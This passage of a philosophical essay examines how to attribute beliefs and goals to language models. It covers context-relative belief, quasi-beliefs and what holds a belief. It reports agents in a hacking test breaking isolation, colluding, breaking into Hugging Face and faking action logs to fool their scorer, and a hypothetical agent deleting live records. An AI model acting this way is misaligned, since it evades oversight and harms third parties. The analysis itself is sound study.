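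Elga and Rayo therefore ask for rows fine enough to capture as many of the subject's rational dispositions as possible, but coarse enough to give a reasonably systematic description. A table with a separate row for every question Jack has ever heard would fit him perfectly, but it wouldn't explain anything about him.

### Between believing and not believing

A table doesn't settle whether the witness believes that the man had a beard. Elga and Rayo reject the rule that having the information in some row is enough, and say that the relation between a table and ordinary talk of belief is too messy for any simple principle. As a rough guide, they use the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's idea that each belief goes with a cluster of dispositions that ordinary people regard as typical of it. Ascribing the belief is appropriate if the table predicts enough of those dispositions.

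Schwitzgebel (2001) argues in *In-Between Believing* that, for any proposition, it may be not quite accurate to say that a person believes it and not quite accurate to say that they don't, and that this is common. In a later example, which Elga and Rayo quote, Juliet has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and argues sincerely and vehemently that the races are equally intelligent. But most of her spontaneous reactions and her judgments of particular people are systematically racist, including when she helps to choose a new office manager. Schwitzgebel (2010) holds in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* that it is not quite right either to ascribe the belief in equality to such a person or to deny that they have it.

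Some philosophers have replied that a middling degree of confidence could explain in-between cases. It may explain some cases, such as a half-forgotten name. But Juliet argues for equality without hesitation, which someone who was only 50 per cent sure of it wouldn't do.

Chalmers applies the idea to language models in reply to the objection that their answers are too unstable for belief. He says that a model that stably gives the same answer to a question plausibly has the corresponding belief, whether true or false. When the answer depends on the prompt, the model seems to lack a stable belief. Chalmers suggests treating it like Schwitzgebel's in-between believers, who lack definite beliefs but perhaps have "some sort of context-relative beliefs".

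Schwitzgebel's verdict and a content-relative attribution are compatible in Juliet's case. "In between" is a fair answer to whether Juliet, taken as a whole, believes in equality, and the content-relative attribution adds that the belief governs her arguments but not her hiring. Egan leaves open how different the two approaches are. They do differ if a subject's dispositions follow no pattern at all. Suppose a model's verdicts on a moral question varied from prompt to prompt, and no way of grouping the prompts made them predictable. We could not then specify a range of situations in which the model holds the belief. "In between" would be the most we could say about that question, though this would not limit what we could say about the model's other beliefs.

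### A log of attitudes

Chalmers also proposes a research programme, propositional interpretability, which aims to explain what an AI system is doing in terms of its particular attitudes. Its central challenge is "thought logging". A thought logger would use facts about a system's computations, and about its surroundings where relevant, to produce a running list of what the system believes, wants and intends. In Chalmers's example, a chess program's log shows, in order, the goal of winning, a judgment with confidence 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move.

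A log of a system's attitudes can't be complete, because a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers would restrict the log to active judgments or to the most significant attitudes. He also allows "generalised" attitudes that don't require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70, so a researcher can log an AI system's goals without first deciding whether it has a mind.

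Present methods fall well short of this, and one of their failures shows why a log needs to include ranges. Researchers studying GPT-J, an older language model, found the activations that mattered most when it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and edited the network there until it answered "Rome". The change spread to related outputs, so the edited model told people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when given "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Chalmers takes this as a sign that the method isn't finding a robust representation of the fact. Jack has the same problem with apartment 23-H. A log entry that said only "GPT-J now believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would lead readers to expect the wrong answer to the reversed prompt. Adding the range "over prompts that start from the tower" would prevent that mistake.

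Other methods read whole propositions from a model's activations. In work that Chalmers describes, Feng and colleagues trained one probe to pick out names, another to pick out countries and a third to detect which name was linked to which country in the model. Together, the probes could show that the model represented Greg as living in Italy. The method covers only the kinds of proposition that researchers have trained probes for, and it doesn't extend in any obvious way to goals. A model's written reasoning is already in sentences and can mention goals, but it often misstates why the model gave an answer and leaves a lot out.

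A log of active judgments doesn't need ranges if it only describes the past, because each entry concerns a single moment. But anyone using the log to predict what the system will do tomorrow has to work out which entries will recur, and in which situations.

### Quasi-beliefs

All this work can't proceed if every mention of a model's beliefs starts an argument about whether models have any. Chalmers offers a way to avoid this in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He contends that the language models people talk to are at least quasi-agents, with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief that p if its behaviour is interpretable as believing that p, on an appropriate scheme of interpretation. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers is only defining a new term. Someone who thinks that real belief requires consciousness can therefore accept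 every claim about quasi-beliefs without changing their view.

Chalmers admits that a system needs very little to have quasi-beliefs. A Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, has them if it carries a map, since it behaves as though it believes the apartment has a certain shape and wants to cover the floor. He also considers the objection that language models are too unstable to have even quasi-beliefs. He replies that a core of consistent behaviour is enough to support many of them, but concedes that models will lack them in some domains because they are inconsistent there. Whether a model has a quasi-belief therefore depends on what the belief is about.

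Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that calling something a "quasi-desire" tells us too little about the system that has it. ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about its user, yet it seems different in kind from a modern model. Congdon's stronger objection is that a model's quasi-beliefs "invert instantly" when it is told to play a villain. If one prompt can do that, Congdon argues, "quasi-belief" no longer describes a psychological state, only a prediction of what the model would say in that context. Congdon prefers to speak of a model's ability to "predict" and "steer", but allows that a few preferences, such as the Claude models' support for animal welfare, do seem to persist across contexts.

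The objection works against a claim that doesn't specify which situations it covers. If someone says that a model believes lying is wrong, and the model praises lying as soon as a user asks it to play a villain, the claim has failed a fair test. But if the claim was only about how the model advises people on real decisions, what it says as a villain doesn't count against it. A single prompt that changes the views a model expresses still matters, because it shows where the claim stops applying, and anyone relying on the belief needs to know how easily a conversation can get there. Congdon's example also doesn't show that the model's behaviour is erratic within each role. A model that drops a character's opinions when the role ends may still be predictable while playing it.

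AI researchers who discussed the term "quasi-belief" online disagreed about whether it helps. One gave the example of a model that might call different software libraries depending on whether it takes the code it is writing to be for Linux, Mac or Windows, so it is useful to ask which it believes. When someone objects that language models don't have beliefs, asking whether the model *quasi-believes* that it is writing for Linux lets the conversation return to the libraries. Others liked the term but warned that people using it could slide from setting aside whether these are real beliefs to assuming that they are not, which is a substantial claim and needs its own argument.

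The main critic argued that the prefix invites people to treat a model's beliefs as roughly like a person's, when they may match closely in some contexts and become bizarre just outside them. People who trusted in a consistent core would then get nasty surprises. The critic compared this to rationalisation, which looks like reasoning but isn't a weaker form of it, and proposed a more radical alternative in which each context has its own notion of belief, with a record of which of the usual consequences of believing something hold there.

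The critic is right that attributing a belief may work in one context and fail in the next, and the prefix "quasi" doesn't warn readers of that. But using a separate word for each context would make some useful discoveries hard to state. If a model calls Linux libraries when writing a program and also gives Linux commands when explaining how to install it, the belief that the user runs Linux accounts for both, and someone who learns of the first behavior can predict the second. Two unrelated notions of belief would hide this connection. Elga and Rayo's aliens need a common way of describing information for the same reason. Researchers can address most of the critic's concern by keeping the word "belief" and stating the range of contexts in which the attribution holds. This also lets them record when a belief carries over from one setting to another.

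### One model in three settings

Suppose a company puts Tern to work on its computer systems. The company has two live databases called Orders and Payroll, and Orders holds customer records. Tern answers questions from staff, writes instructions for them to follow, and runs clean-up commands as an agent. Engineers test Tern 100 times in each of these three settings and draw up an access table for Orders.

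| Setting | What Tern does | Information available there |
|---|---|---|
| Answering staff questions | States that Orders is live in 97 trials | Orders is live |
| Writing instructions for staff | Tells them to back up Orders first in 94 trials | Orders is live |
| Running clean-up commands | Deletes old records without a backup, noting "test copy" in the log, in 91 trials | Orders is a test copy |

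In all three settings Tern treats Payroll as live, and when it runs commands there it almost always makes a backup first.

Several claims about Tern as a whole are false. "Tern doesn't care about losing data" doesn't explain why it backs up Payroll. "Tern has no beliefs about the company's databases" would lead the engineers to expect disorder, but each row is orderly. "Tern is unsure whether Orders is live" is also false. Elga and Rayo note that a table can list degrees of confidence instead of plain information. The rational act in each setting is then the one with the highest expected value, given the confidence on that row. Suppose a backup takes one hour of work and deleting live records without one loses 100 hours of work. A backup is then worth making whenever Tern's confidence that Orders is live is above 0.01, so an agent that was merely unsure would back up Orders every time, and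 Tern doesn't.

"Tern knows that Orders is live" is harder to classify, for the reason Lewis gave. If a sentence only has to hold in one setting, this one is true, but so is "Tern believes that Orders is a test copy". If it has to hold in every setting, both are false. "Tern believes that Orders is both live and a test copy" is false in every row.

The tests support narrower claims. When Tern answers questions or writes instructions, it believes that Orders is live, with a reliability of at least 0.94 in each setting. When it runs clean-up commands, it believes that Orders is a test copy, with a reliability of 0.91. It has the goal of protecting live data in all three settings, which is the widest claim these tests could support.

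These claims also help the engineers decide what to try. Teaching Tern again that Orders is live would probably achieve little, since it already answers correctly 97 times in 100. They could instead make it state which databases are live just before it runs any command, and then see whether it uses that information in the third row's task. A second model might do the reverse, describing Orders to staff as a test copy but backing it up before every deletion. "Confused about Orders" would describe both models equally well, but the company could safely let the second model run the commands, though it shouldn't let it write the instructions. For a job outside the table, such as planning a move to new servers, the engineers would have to run more tests on either model.

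## The case for first settling who holds the belief

The table for Orders describes Tern as one believer with different information in each of three jobs. But suppose the engineers ran all 300 trials as separate conversations, which share only the weights and whatever the engineers put in the prompts. A reader could then take the table to describe many agents. On this reading, the agents that answer questions believe that Orders is live, the ones that run commands believe that it is a test copy, and no agent believes both. Likewise, a model that plays chess in one conversation and writes poems in another may be two agents, one that wants to checkmate its opponent and one that wants its lines to scan. Each agent is consistent, and confusion arises only when someone combines their goals into a single list of what "the model" wants.

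Goldstein and Levinstein offered this as one reply to the objection that models are too unstable to have beliefs. Simon Goldstein goes further in a comment on the blog pauldfr. He suspects that people often talk of role play because they mistakenly look for one list of attitudes that fits a whole model. In his view, beliefs and desires belong to individual agents, roughly one per conversation. If so, we need to know which agent holds a belief before we ask which domains it covers. Otherwise, we may mistake a disagreement between two agents for a conflict within one.

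### Choosing a holder by how well it predicts

In *What Does ChatGPT Want?*, Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) propose a way of finding the agents. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) summarise it in *Where is the Mind?*. Goldstein and Lederman are interpretationists, so they look for entities whose behaviour can be predicted well from a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing those entities too finely.

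The test's two requirements, consistency and predictive value, are hard to meet together. If the whole model is one agent, it wants to win at chess, write good verse and do whatever else any user has asked for, and that list doesn't help predict what it will do next. If every reply is a separate agent, each is easy to make consistent but has no later behaviour to predict. Treating each conversation as having its own agent is a useful middle option. On Goldstein and Lederman's account, that agent tends to be helpful, honest and harmless, as developers intended in post-training, and also has whatever goals the prompt gives it. The agents in a chess conversation and a poetry conversation therefore share most of their desires, so someone who has observed the first can already predict a good deal about the second.

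Goldstein regards these as real beliefs and desires. On this view, beliefs exist if and only if the best theory of behaviour includes them, just as tectonic plates exist if and only if the best theory of geology includes them.

The same test can also show that there are fewer minds than there seem to be. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) gives the example of Roberta and Callum, who play Dungeons and Dragons as the Ruthless Queen and Cadenza the Bard. Callum can predict the Queen's outbursts from Roberta's wish to keep the game going and her beliefs about the Queen. He can also predict them from what the Queen wants, which suggests four minds at the table. But only Roberta's wish and beliefs also predict what Roberta will do when someone breaks character to argue about the rules. Two minds explain everything that four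 would and more, so an interpretationist should count two.

### Weights, hardware, instance, thread

When people say that "Claude believes" something, they usually mean that the trained network holds the belief. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chalmers rejects the network as the holder for three reasons. It is an abstract function, which might never run on a computer. It doesn't change during a conversation, whereas an interlocutor does. And it behaves so differently in different contexts that no coherent set of attitudes describes it. Only the last reason bears on prediction, and it has exceptions. Tern says "Canberra" in every conversation, so the network is a good holder for that belief.

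Although a particular chip exists and changes over time, treating it as the believer would mix parts of unrelated conversations and split up single ones. A chip may work on many conversations at once, and a provider may send successive messages in one conversation to servers in different states.

Many philosophers therefore attribute the belief to the instance, which is the model as it runs on one conversation, whatever machines do the computing. The difficulty with this view is that some services switch models partway through a conversation, for example by sending an easy question to a fast model and the next, harder one to a model that reasons at length. The instance view then implies that the user has talked to two interlocutors, even if they thought there was only one.

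Chalmers avoids this result by identifying the interlocutor with a thread. In the definition that Congdon quotes, one instance is the successor of another if it receives the other's conversational history, including the latest input and output, as its own context. A thread is a series of instances linked in this way, or more precisely a series of the stretches in which each instance handles one step. Chalmers wants the holder of the belief to actually process the inputs and produce the outputs, last through the conversation, be a single system, and have coherent attitudes that match the ones it appears to have. The thread lasts through the conversation, but it is scattered over different machines and models.

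Keeling and Street also allow the interlocutor to survive a change of model, but for a different reason. They think the character a user talks to arises in the exchange between user and model, so it isn't inside any one network. They compare it to the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a role that passes from one person to another. The character continues as long as each new model keeps its beliefs and aims.

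Congdon doubts that threads identify anything so stable. A service could in principle alternate between two companies' models at every token, and Congdon expects, without having tried it, that the text would still be coherent. Congdon concludes that if threads exist at all, they exist only token by token. By Goldstein and Lederman's test, that division is far too fine, since nothing that lasts for one token can hold an opinion. But the example weakens the inference from a coherent conversation to a single underlying system. Congdon also points out that a user can tell the model to act as a Python interpreter and output only code, in which case the thread continues even though the interlocutor has apparently gone.

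### Whether anything connects the steps

Jonathan Birch (2025) rejects all these candidates in *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto*. One step of a conversation may run in Vancouver, the next in Virginia and the next in Texas. Birch holds that only the text so far and an abstract similarity of weights connect these steps. He allows that a single pass through the network might have momentary mental states, but calls the lasting companion that users seem to meet a "persisting interlocutor illusion". A patient who sees a new doctor at every visit doesn't have one doctor merely because each reads the previous one's notes. Keeling and Street reply that two runs of one network are duplicates, with the same memories and dispositions, so the comparison would need the new doctor to be a duplicate of the old one.

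Beckmann and Butlin answer Birch by describing what attention does. Attention heads are the parts of the network that move information between tokens. When the network processes a token, each head computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, and the software stores both. The key indicates what kind of information is available at that token, and the value contains the information. At a later token, the head computes a query, compares it with the stored keys, and adds in the stored values in proportion to how well their keys match the query. In the model Llama 3 70B, eight heads in each of 80 layers can draw on 100 earlier tokens when the model processes token 101. That makes 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 connections, each carrying 128 numbers.

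Some of what passes along these connections resembles an intention. Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and found a state representing "rabbit" active at the line break, before Claude wrote any of its answer. Attention then carried that state forward while Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Suppose the service had switched to another model after "His hunger". The new model would have received those two words but not the plan, and might have continued with "grew into a lifelong habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that switching models also switches minds, which is why they prefer the instance to the thread.

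Beckmann and Butlin concede more to Birch than they may seem to. When a conversation moves to another server, the system usually discards the stored keys and values and recomputes them from the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin still count this as the same instance, because the same weights applied to the same text produce almost exactly the same states. The stored states therefore contain almost nothing that the text and weights don't already determine. Birch was right about what connects the steps but, at least for a single model, probably wrong to think the connection so thin, since the same text and weights are enough to recreate even an unstated plan to end on "rabbit".

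Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment, on one model and one conversation, which gives preliminary evidence that later steps use the stored states. They gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which it had drifted into describing itself as conscious. Then they altered the stored keys and values for the model's own earlier words, without changing the text, and the model took on a different character. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original states and a "language model" every time with the altered ones.

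Birch is mainly concerned with whether there is anyone for the user to befriend. Predicting the next message doesn't depend on whether the "rabbit" state survived or the new server rebuilt it.

### Characters as holders

An instance can also change drastically while the model stays the same, as the conscious-sounding Qwen did. Beckmann and Butlin think earlier work on what holds a belief neglected this. They draw on research into persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits.

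To find one, Chen and colleagues (2025) prompted a model to display a trait such as sycophancy, prompted it again to suppress the trait, and compared the activations. The difference gives a direction. How far the activations lie along it helps to predict whether the model is about to flatter someone. Pushing the activations further along it increases flattery, and pushing them back reduces it. Loi (2026) cautions in *This Is So Claude!* that such a direction depends on the contrast the researchers chose and does not summarize the model's character.

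Lu and colleagues (2026) studied how characters are arranged in the activations of three models. They had each model answer questions in 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. The activations have thousands of dimensions, but four directions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation between roles in Gemma 2 27B, eight in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. The most important direction, which they named the assistant axis, has teachers and librarians at one end and ghosts and demons at the other. When a user kept asking Qwen to attend to its own experience, its activations drifted away from the assistant end and it began to claim consciousness. Beckmann and Butlin call the character that results from this drift Aura, a name they take from Chalmers. When Lu and colleagues prevented the drift, the claims disappeared.

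They suggest that models settle into a few regions of this space and tend to stay there, and that each region is a persona. The evidence is strongest for the helpful assistant, but there is also some for Aura and for a malicious persona that narrow training can bring out. This gives them two further candidates.

On the *instance-persona view*, a mind is the part of one conversation in which one persona is active. A conversation that drifts from the assistant to Aura then contains two minds in succession, each with coherent values, rather than the instance view's one mind with incompatible values. But Aura has access to everything the assistant learned, so it would be a mind that begins with another mind's memories. People generally count Phineas Gage, a railway worker, as one person, even though his personality notoriously changed after an iron rod went through his brain. The timing is odd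 too, because in another small experiment Beckmann and Butlin found that the model's persona didn't seem to be active while the model was processing the user's words. Either the mind stops existing whenever the model is processing the user's words, or it persists because the model is ready to resume the same persona.

On the *model-persona view*, a mind is the set of mechanisms in a running model that produces its behaviour whenever a given persona is active, in any conversation. A user whose account is deleted might get Aura to reappear in a new conversation and feel that they had recovered an old friend. The model-persona view makes sense of that feeling, but nothing that Aura learned in the first conversation is available in the second. And if two users give Aura incompatible news, a single mind believes both reports. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a mind with many branches can believe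 different things on different branches, much as a person believes different things at different times. That is fair, but it means that we can't predict anything from "Aura believes the news" until we know which conversation is meant. The view also needs personas to have real boundaries, so that researchers can recognise the same one twice. And if training ever left a model with only the assistant persona, there would be one mind per model, which is close to the view Chalmers rejected.

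Loi doubts that sameness of character alone can settle who holds the belief. A new conversation, another company's model or a human parodist could reproduce Claude's manner, and that manner could also disappear over one long conversation.

A persona also differs from a role it plays. Beckmann and Butlin report that a helpful assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, while a model pushed more deeply into the character does not. The model that refuses is like an actor playing a role. The assistant's values predict both what it says in character and what it refuses, so there is no need to posit a separate Voldemort agent. Once the refusals stop, the assistant's values no longer predict what the model does, and an observer has a reason to posit a second agent.

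### Changing the subject but not the holder

Suppose a user tells Tern about a serious peanut allergy and asks for ten dinner recipes. Tern leaves peanuts out of all ten. The user then asks for ten homemade hand creams for their own use, and Tern puts peanut oil in six. When the user asks for more dinners, Tern leaves peanuts out again. All this happens in one conversation with one model, whose tone stays the same and whose activations stay at the assistant end of the axis. The next day, the user asks for recipes in a new conversation, which has no access to the old one, and doesn't mention the allergy. Tern suggests chicken satay, which is usually served with peanut sauce.

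If belief is relative only to a holder, the agent in the first conversation believes the user is allergic, whatever the subject, whereas if belief is relative only to a domain, Tern believes this for questions about food in every conversation.

| Situation | Prediction from the holder alone | Prediction from the domain alone | What Tern does |
|---|---|---|---|
| First conversation, recipes | No peanuts | No peanuts | No peanuts |
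| First conversation, hand creams | No peanuts | None | Peanut oil in six of ten |
| New conversation, recipes | None | No peanuts | Suggests satay |

Each account makes one false prediction. The claim that fits is "In the first conversation, Tern believes that the user is allergic to peanuts, over questions about food", which specifies both the holder and the domain. Before accepting it, someone should check whether Tern simply thinks peanut oil is harmless on the skin. If Tern warns other users with the allergy against creams containing peanut oil, that explanation is wrong.

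No choice of holder explains the hand creams, because the weights, the instance, the thread and the persona were the same throughout. The hardware may have changed, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if the servers had switched each time the user changed the subject. The change of subject is also the only sign that a new agent might have taken over while the creams were discussed, since the record of the conversation, the manner and the wish to help all stayed the same. An agent with exactly the boundaries of a subject would just be a domain, and Goldstein and Lederman's warning against slicing too finely seems designed for this case.

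The satay example shows the merit in asking who holds a belief. Nobody should accuse Tern of forgetting the allergy, since nothing in the new conversation mentioned it. A conversation is a good default guide to which facts about a user a model can draw on, and to which of its own statements it should be able to reconcile. Conflicting answers in separate conversations may only reflect different information, but a conflict within one conversation needs some other explanation.

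The best choice of holder depends on the belief or goal, so the holder doesn't have to be settled first. Tern's belief about Canberra belongs to the weights, its belief about the allergy belongs to one conversation, and a dislike of being monitored that appears whenever a model becomes Aura would belong to that persona. Loi describes work by Douglas and colleagues (2026), who find six coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI self, including the weights, the instance, the character and the system with its surrounding software. Someone who had to choose among them before attributing any beliefs would lack the evidence that could guide the choice.

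Calling the engineers' 300 conversations 300 agents removes the contradiction, but it doesn't explain why 91 of the 100 agents that ran commands made the same mistake. The job they were doing does predict that. To test whether separating the conversations also matters, the engineers could have Tern answer a question about Orders, write the instructions and run the clean-up in a single conversation. If Tern now makes a backup, the agents that ran commands probably lacked information that the others had, and passing notes between conversations may be enough. If it states that Orders is live and then deletes the records anyway, the notes won't help.

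## The case against attributing beliefs or goals at all

The engineers assume that Tern has beliefs, whether they sort them by conversation or by job. A sceptic would reply that they have only sorted its outputs, and that Tern no more believes Orders is live than a calendar believes it is Tuesday. Limiting the claim to one domain wouldn't answer this objection, because something that can't have beliefs can't have one about a database. But many sceptical arguments don't show that Tern can't have beliefs. Some count against only certain beliefs, and others against what people infer from the word "belief".

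### Knowing which words come next

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warns that words such as "knows" and "believes" lead people to see these systems as more human than they are. Someone who gives a language model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are likely to come next in human writing. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer, and so is "the Shire" if the prompt is about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed. The network does the same thing in both cases, although one answer is about a real person and the other about a fictional place. Shanahan concludes that knowing which words usually follow others is different from knowing that something is the case.

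A chatbot is more than the bare network, so Shanahan gives a separate argument about an imaginary one called BOT. When asked, both BOT and a man called Bob say that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Bob understands that a person asked him, and if someone doubts his answer he can consult a book, ask an expert or argue the point. BOT can do none of this. Shanahan doesn't mind people casually saying that BOT "knows" the answer, but he thinks a system can't literally have beliefs unless it can check its words against the world or against what other speakers say.

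Shanahan's argument covers "any beliefs at all", so BOT wouldn't qualify as having a belief about Burundi even if it answered every question about African geography correctly. Many current systems, however, have abilities that BOT lacked. A coding agent that expects a test to pass can run the test, read the error message and revise its code, though it may have no comparable way to check its moral judgments about promises. If access to the facts is what matters, the agent could qualify as having beliefs about its code but not about ethics. Shanahan's paper leaves open whether more capable systems could be described as having beliefs. In a 2024 follow-up note, he rejected the reading of the paper as reductionist and explained that his subject was how people use words.

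His argument about the bare network is weaker. He wrote that its mechanisms "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth" of the sentences it predicts. But Othello-GPT learned to keep track of the board from training only on sequences of moves, so the fact that language models predict sequences doesn't rule out that they track truth.

### A character without an actor

In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan and two colleagues later proposed a way to keep the everyday words: treat a chatbot as playing a character, and apply "believes" and "wants" to the character. One of their examples is the game of twenty questions. A chatbot says it has thought of an object, answers the user's questions and then names the object. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. Unlike a person playing the game, the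 chatbot apparently hadn't settled on an object at the start.

This is a good reason to reject the claim that the chatbot was thinking of a particular object, but the same test supports other claims. If a user repeatedly asks Tern for the capital of Australia, it answers "Canberra" every time. When Claude wrote its rhyme about the starving rabbit, researchers found the plan inside the model before it began the line. Each attribution therefore has to be tested separately.

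*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) calls the general position "mere roleplay". It lets people talk about a chatbot's beliefs without meaning it literally, as they would talk about the beliefs of a character in a novel. Shevlin doubts that users can keep this attitude towards products that companies design to seem human. He cites a survey of more than 3,000 people in 70 countries, in which about a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was sentient or conscious. He also points out that role-play normally requires an actor. Someone playing Hamlet has their own beliefs about the script and the stage, and it is unclear what would take the place of those beliefs if there were only the character.

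In Tern's case, attributing the belief about Canberra to a character instead of the model changes none of the predictions. The role-play view therefore concerns what holds the belief and how literally to take the word "belief", and doesn't affect how far the belief extends.

### When a simpler explanation is enough

People often say that a language model is "just" predicting the next token, or just multiplying matrices, so there is no need to talk about its beliefs. Shevlin calls this the "mindless machines" view. He replies with a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr between what a system computes, the procedure it follows, and the physical machinery that carries it out. A description of the machinery usually doesn't rule out the other two kinds of description. Shevlin adds that some mental concepts are "deep", meaning that whether they apply depends on how the machinery works.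 He counts belief and desire as "shallow", so very different machines could have them.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025), by Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues including Shevlin, sets two conditions for dismissing a belief in this way. The simpler explanation has to compete with the one that mentions the belief, and it has to be better. Next-token prediction often fails the first condition, because completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can be both a prediction of the next word and a piece of reasoning. It often fails the second too, because it fits any output. "Tern predicts the next token" would have been just as true if Tern had answered "Sydney".

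Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a model's training is a reason to dismiss its reports of conscious experience, because training on people's descriptions of their own experiences may fully explain those reports. This kind of argument therefore defeats some attributions but not others, depending on what is being attributed. Grzankowski and colleagues would attribute beliefs and desires on ordinary evidence unless there is a reason not to, but would be much more cautious about consciousness.

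A second common argument is based on language models' failures. If a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, the tutor should suspect memorisation or cheating. Language models have failed in a similar way on an old riddle, in which a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" Models correctly answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother, but kept giving this answer when users changed the riddle so that the mother had died. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that people have predictable lapses too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah's ark.

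As with Congdon's villain example, these failures count against a broad claim, such as "this model can reason about families", but not against a claim limited in advance to situations where the model succeeds.

Some failures don't follow human subject boundaries. Language models had trouble counting the letter *r* in "strawberry" because they may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters. This fits Ibrahim and Cheng's (2026) complaint that language model researchers borrow too many assumptions from the human case, such as that models should reason in ordinary language or take tests written for people, and so overlook other approaches. The complaint is a reason to be careful about sorting beliefs by subject, not an argument that models lack beliefs. A teacher treats spelling as one subject, but Tern's successes at it might depend on how each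 word divides into tokens.

One argument would rule out attributing beliefs or goals in any domain. Emily Bender and others have argued that training on text never involves sharing thoughts with a listener, so the resulting model can't mean anything by its words. The philosopher Hilary Putnam similarly described an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill, and its trail isn't a picture of him. If Tern's history disqualifies it in the same way, it has no belief about Canberra either. But the argument assumes that only one kind of history can produce meaning, which its opponents dispute. Tern also answers questions about capitals reliably, whereas the ant's trail was a fluke that gives no reason to expect another likeness.

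### Purposes from outside

A sceptic about AI goals can still accept that they exist. Shea (2026) argues in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, have purposes, but that these come from outside, whereas living things have purposes of their own. He thinks this is true even of systems that start pursuing goals that conflict with what people want. He sees "tiny hints" that AI could develop purposes of its own, and thinks people could choose to keep it from going further.

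The outside origin of an AI system's goals matters for whether anyone can wrong the system by frustrating them, but it doesn't make the goals less real or less useful for prediction. A chess program got the aim of winning from its programmers, and we can still predict its moves from that aim. Fourie (2025) also treats the ends of AI systems as imposed by design, training and deployment, and uses this to explain why they might seek resources or try to preserve themselves. A system given a long-term end may need to do both to achieve it. The office agent that kept its access to everything might have done so only to book the meetings its owners asked for.

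Shea's earlier argument in *Representation and Agency* bears more directly on local goals. An agent with several goals has to weigh them against one another in a fairly stable way, or one action will undo what another achieved. A person at a buffet, for example, wants food but also their friends' respect, so they don't gorge themselves. People often fall short of this stability, and Shea treats coherence as a matter of degree.

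Suppose Tern aimed to keep a database small when it ran clean-up commands and to keep the records complete when it wrote reports, so that every night it deleted what it had restored during the day. Each goal would predict Tern's behaviour in one setting, and an auditor would want to know about both. But on Shea's account, Tern would be less of an agent than a system that balanced the two goals. His argument is compatible with attributing each goal to Tern in its own setting, but counts against combining them into a claim about Tern as a whole.

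### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards switched off. In each of the 898 tasks in the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a particular software flaw and bring back a hidden string, or "flag", as proof. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart and offline, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

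METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces much of this to the agents' mistake about how they would be scored. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete in the intended way. Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flags without exploiting anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check their records and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the calculated flags. Instead they looked for ways to deceive the scorer, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. METR had AI tools classify the motives of 100 agents that joined when the attack was growing fastest. The tools classified 97 as wanting information about the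 scorer or access to it, though METR had no time to check the classifications closely.

Raphaël Millière, who wrote *The Philosophy of Language Models* with Cameron Buckner, defends describing these agents in terms of beliefs and goals. He argues that this summarises a lot of behaviour in a few words and yields a testable prediction, that the agents would have stopped if they had learned the truth about the scorer.

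Attributing goals and beliefs does give a more compact account of the agents' behavior. OpenAI explained the conduct as reward hacking, which means earning a good score without doing the task as intended, and said that the agents were looking for solutions online. But an agent that only wanted a good score, and knew a correct flag, would have submitted it. Some agents warned newcomers not to look at the calculated flags for their own tasks. That warning makes sense for an agent trying to cheat only if it also believes that the scorer will search its records for when it first saw the flag.

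The belief also had limits. Agents experimented with faking the record of their actions but showed no interest in altering their written reasoning, which a scorer with the full record could also have read. In the cases METR saw, they wanted to fool the automated scorer and weren't thinking about human readers. It is therefore too broad to say that the agents were trying to hide what they did. It is also inaccurate to say that all of them lacked scruples. One agent asked the others whether it could email a researcher for access to a dataset, and dropped the idea after a second objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get in). They had this exchange while using a computer that agents had already broken into.

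Nobody has tested Millière's prediction on the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI shut that model down after the incident, and METR couldn't query it. The prediction is probably also too strong. The AI tools marked 66 of the 100 agents as having a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. Some of these might have carried on for a while after learning that they could pass. A more careful prediction is that most agents with a correct flag would have submitted it and left Hugging Face alone.

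### Who gets the blame

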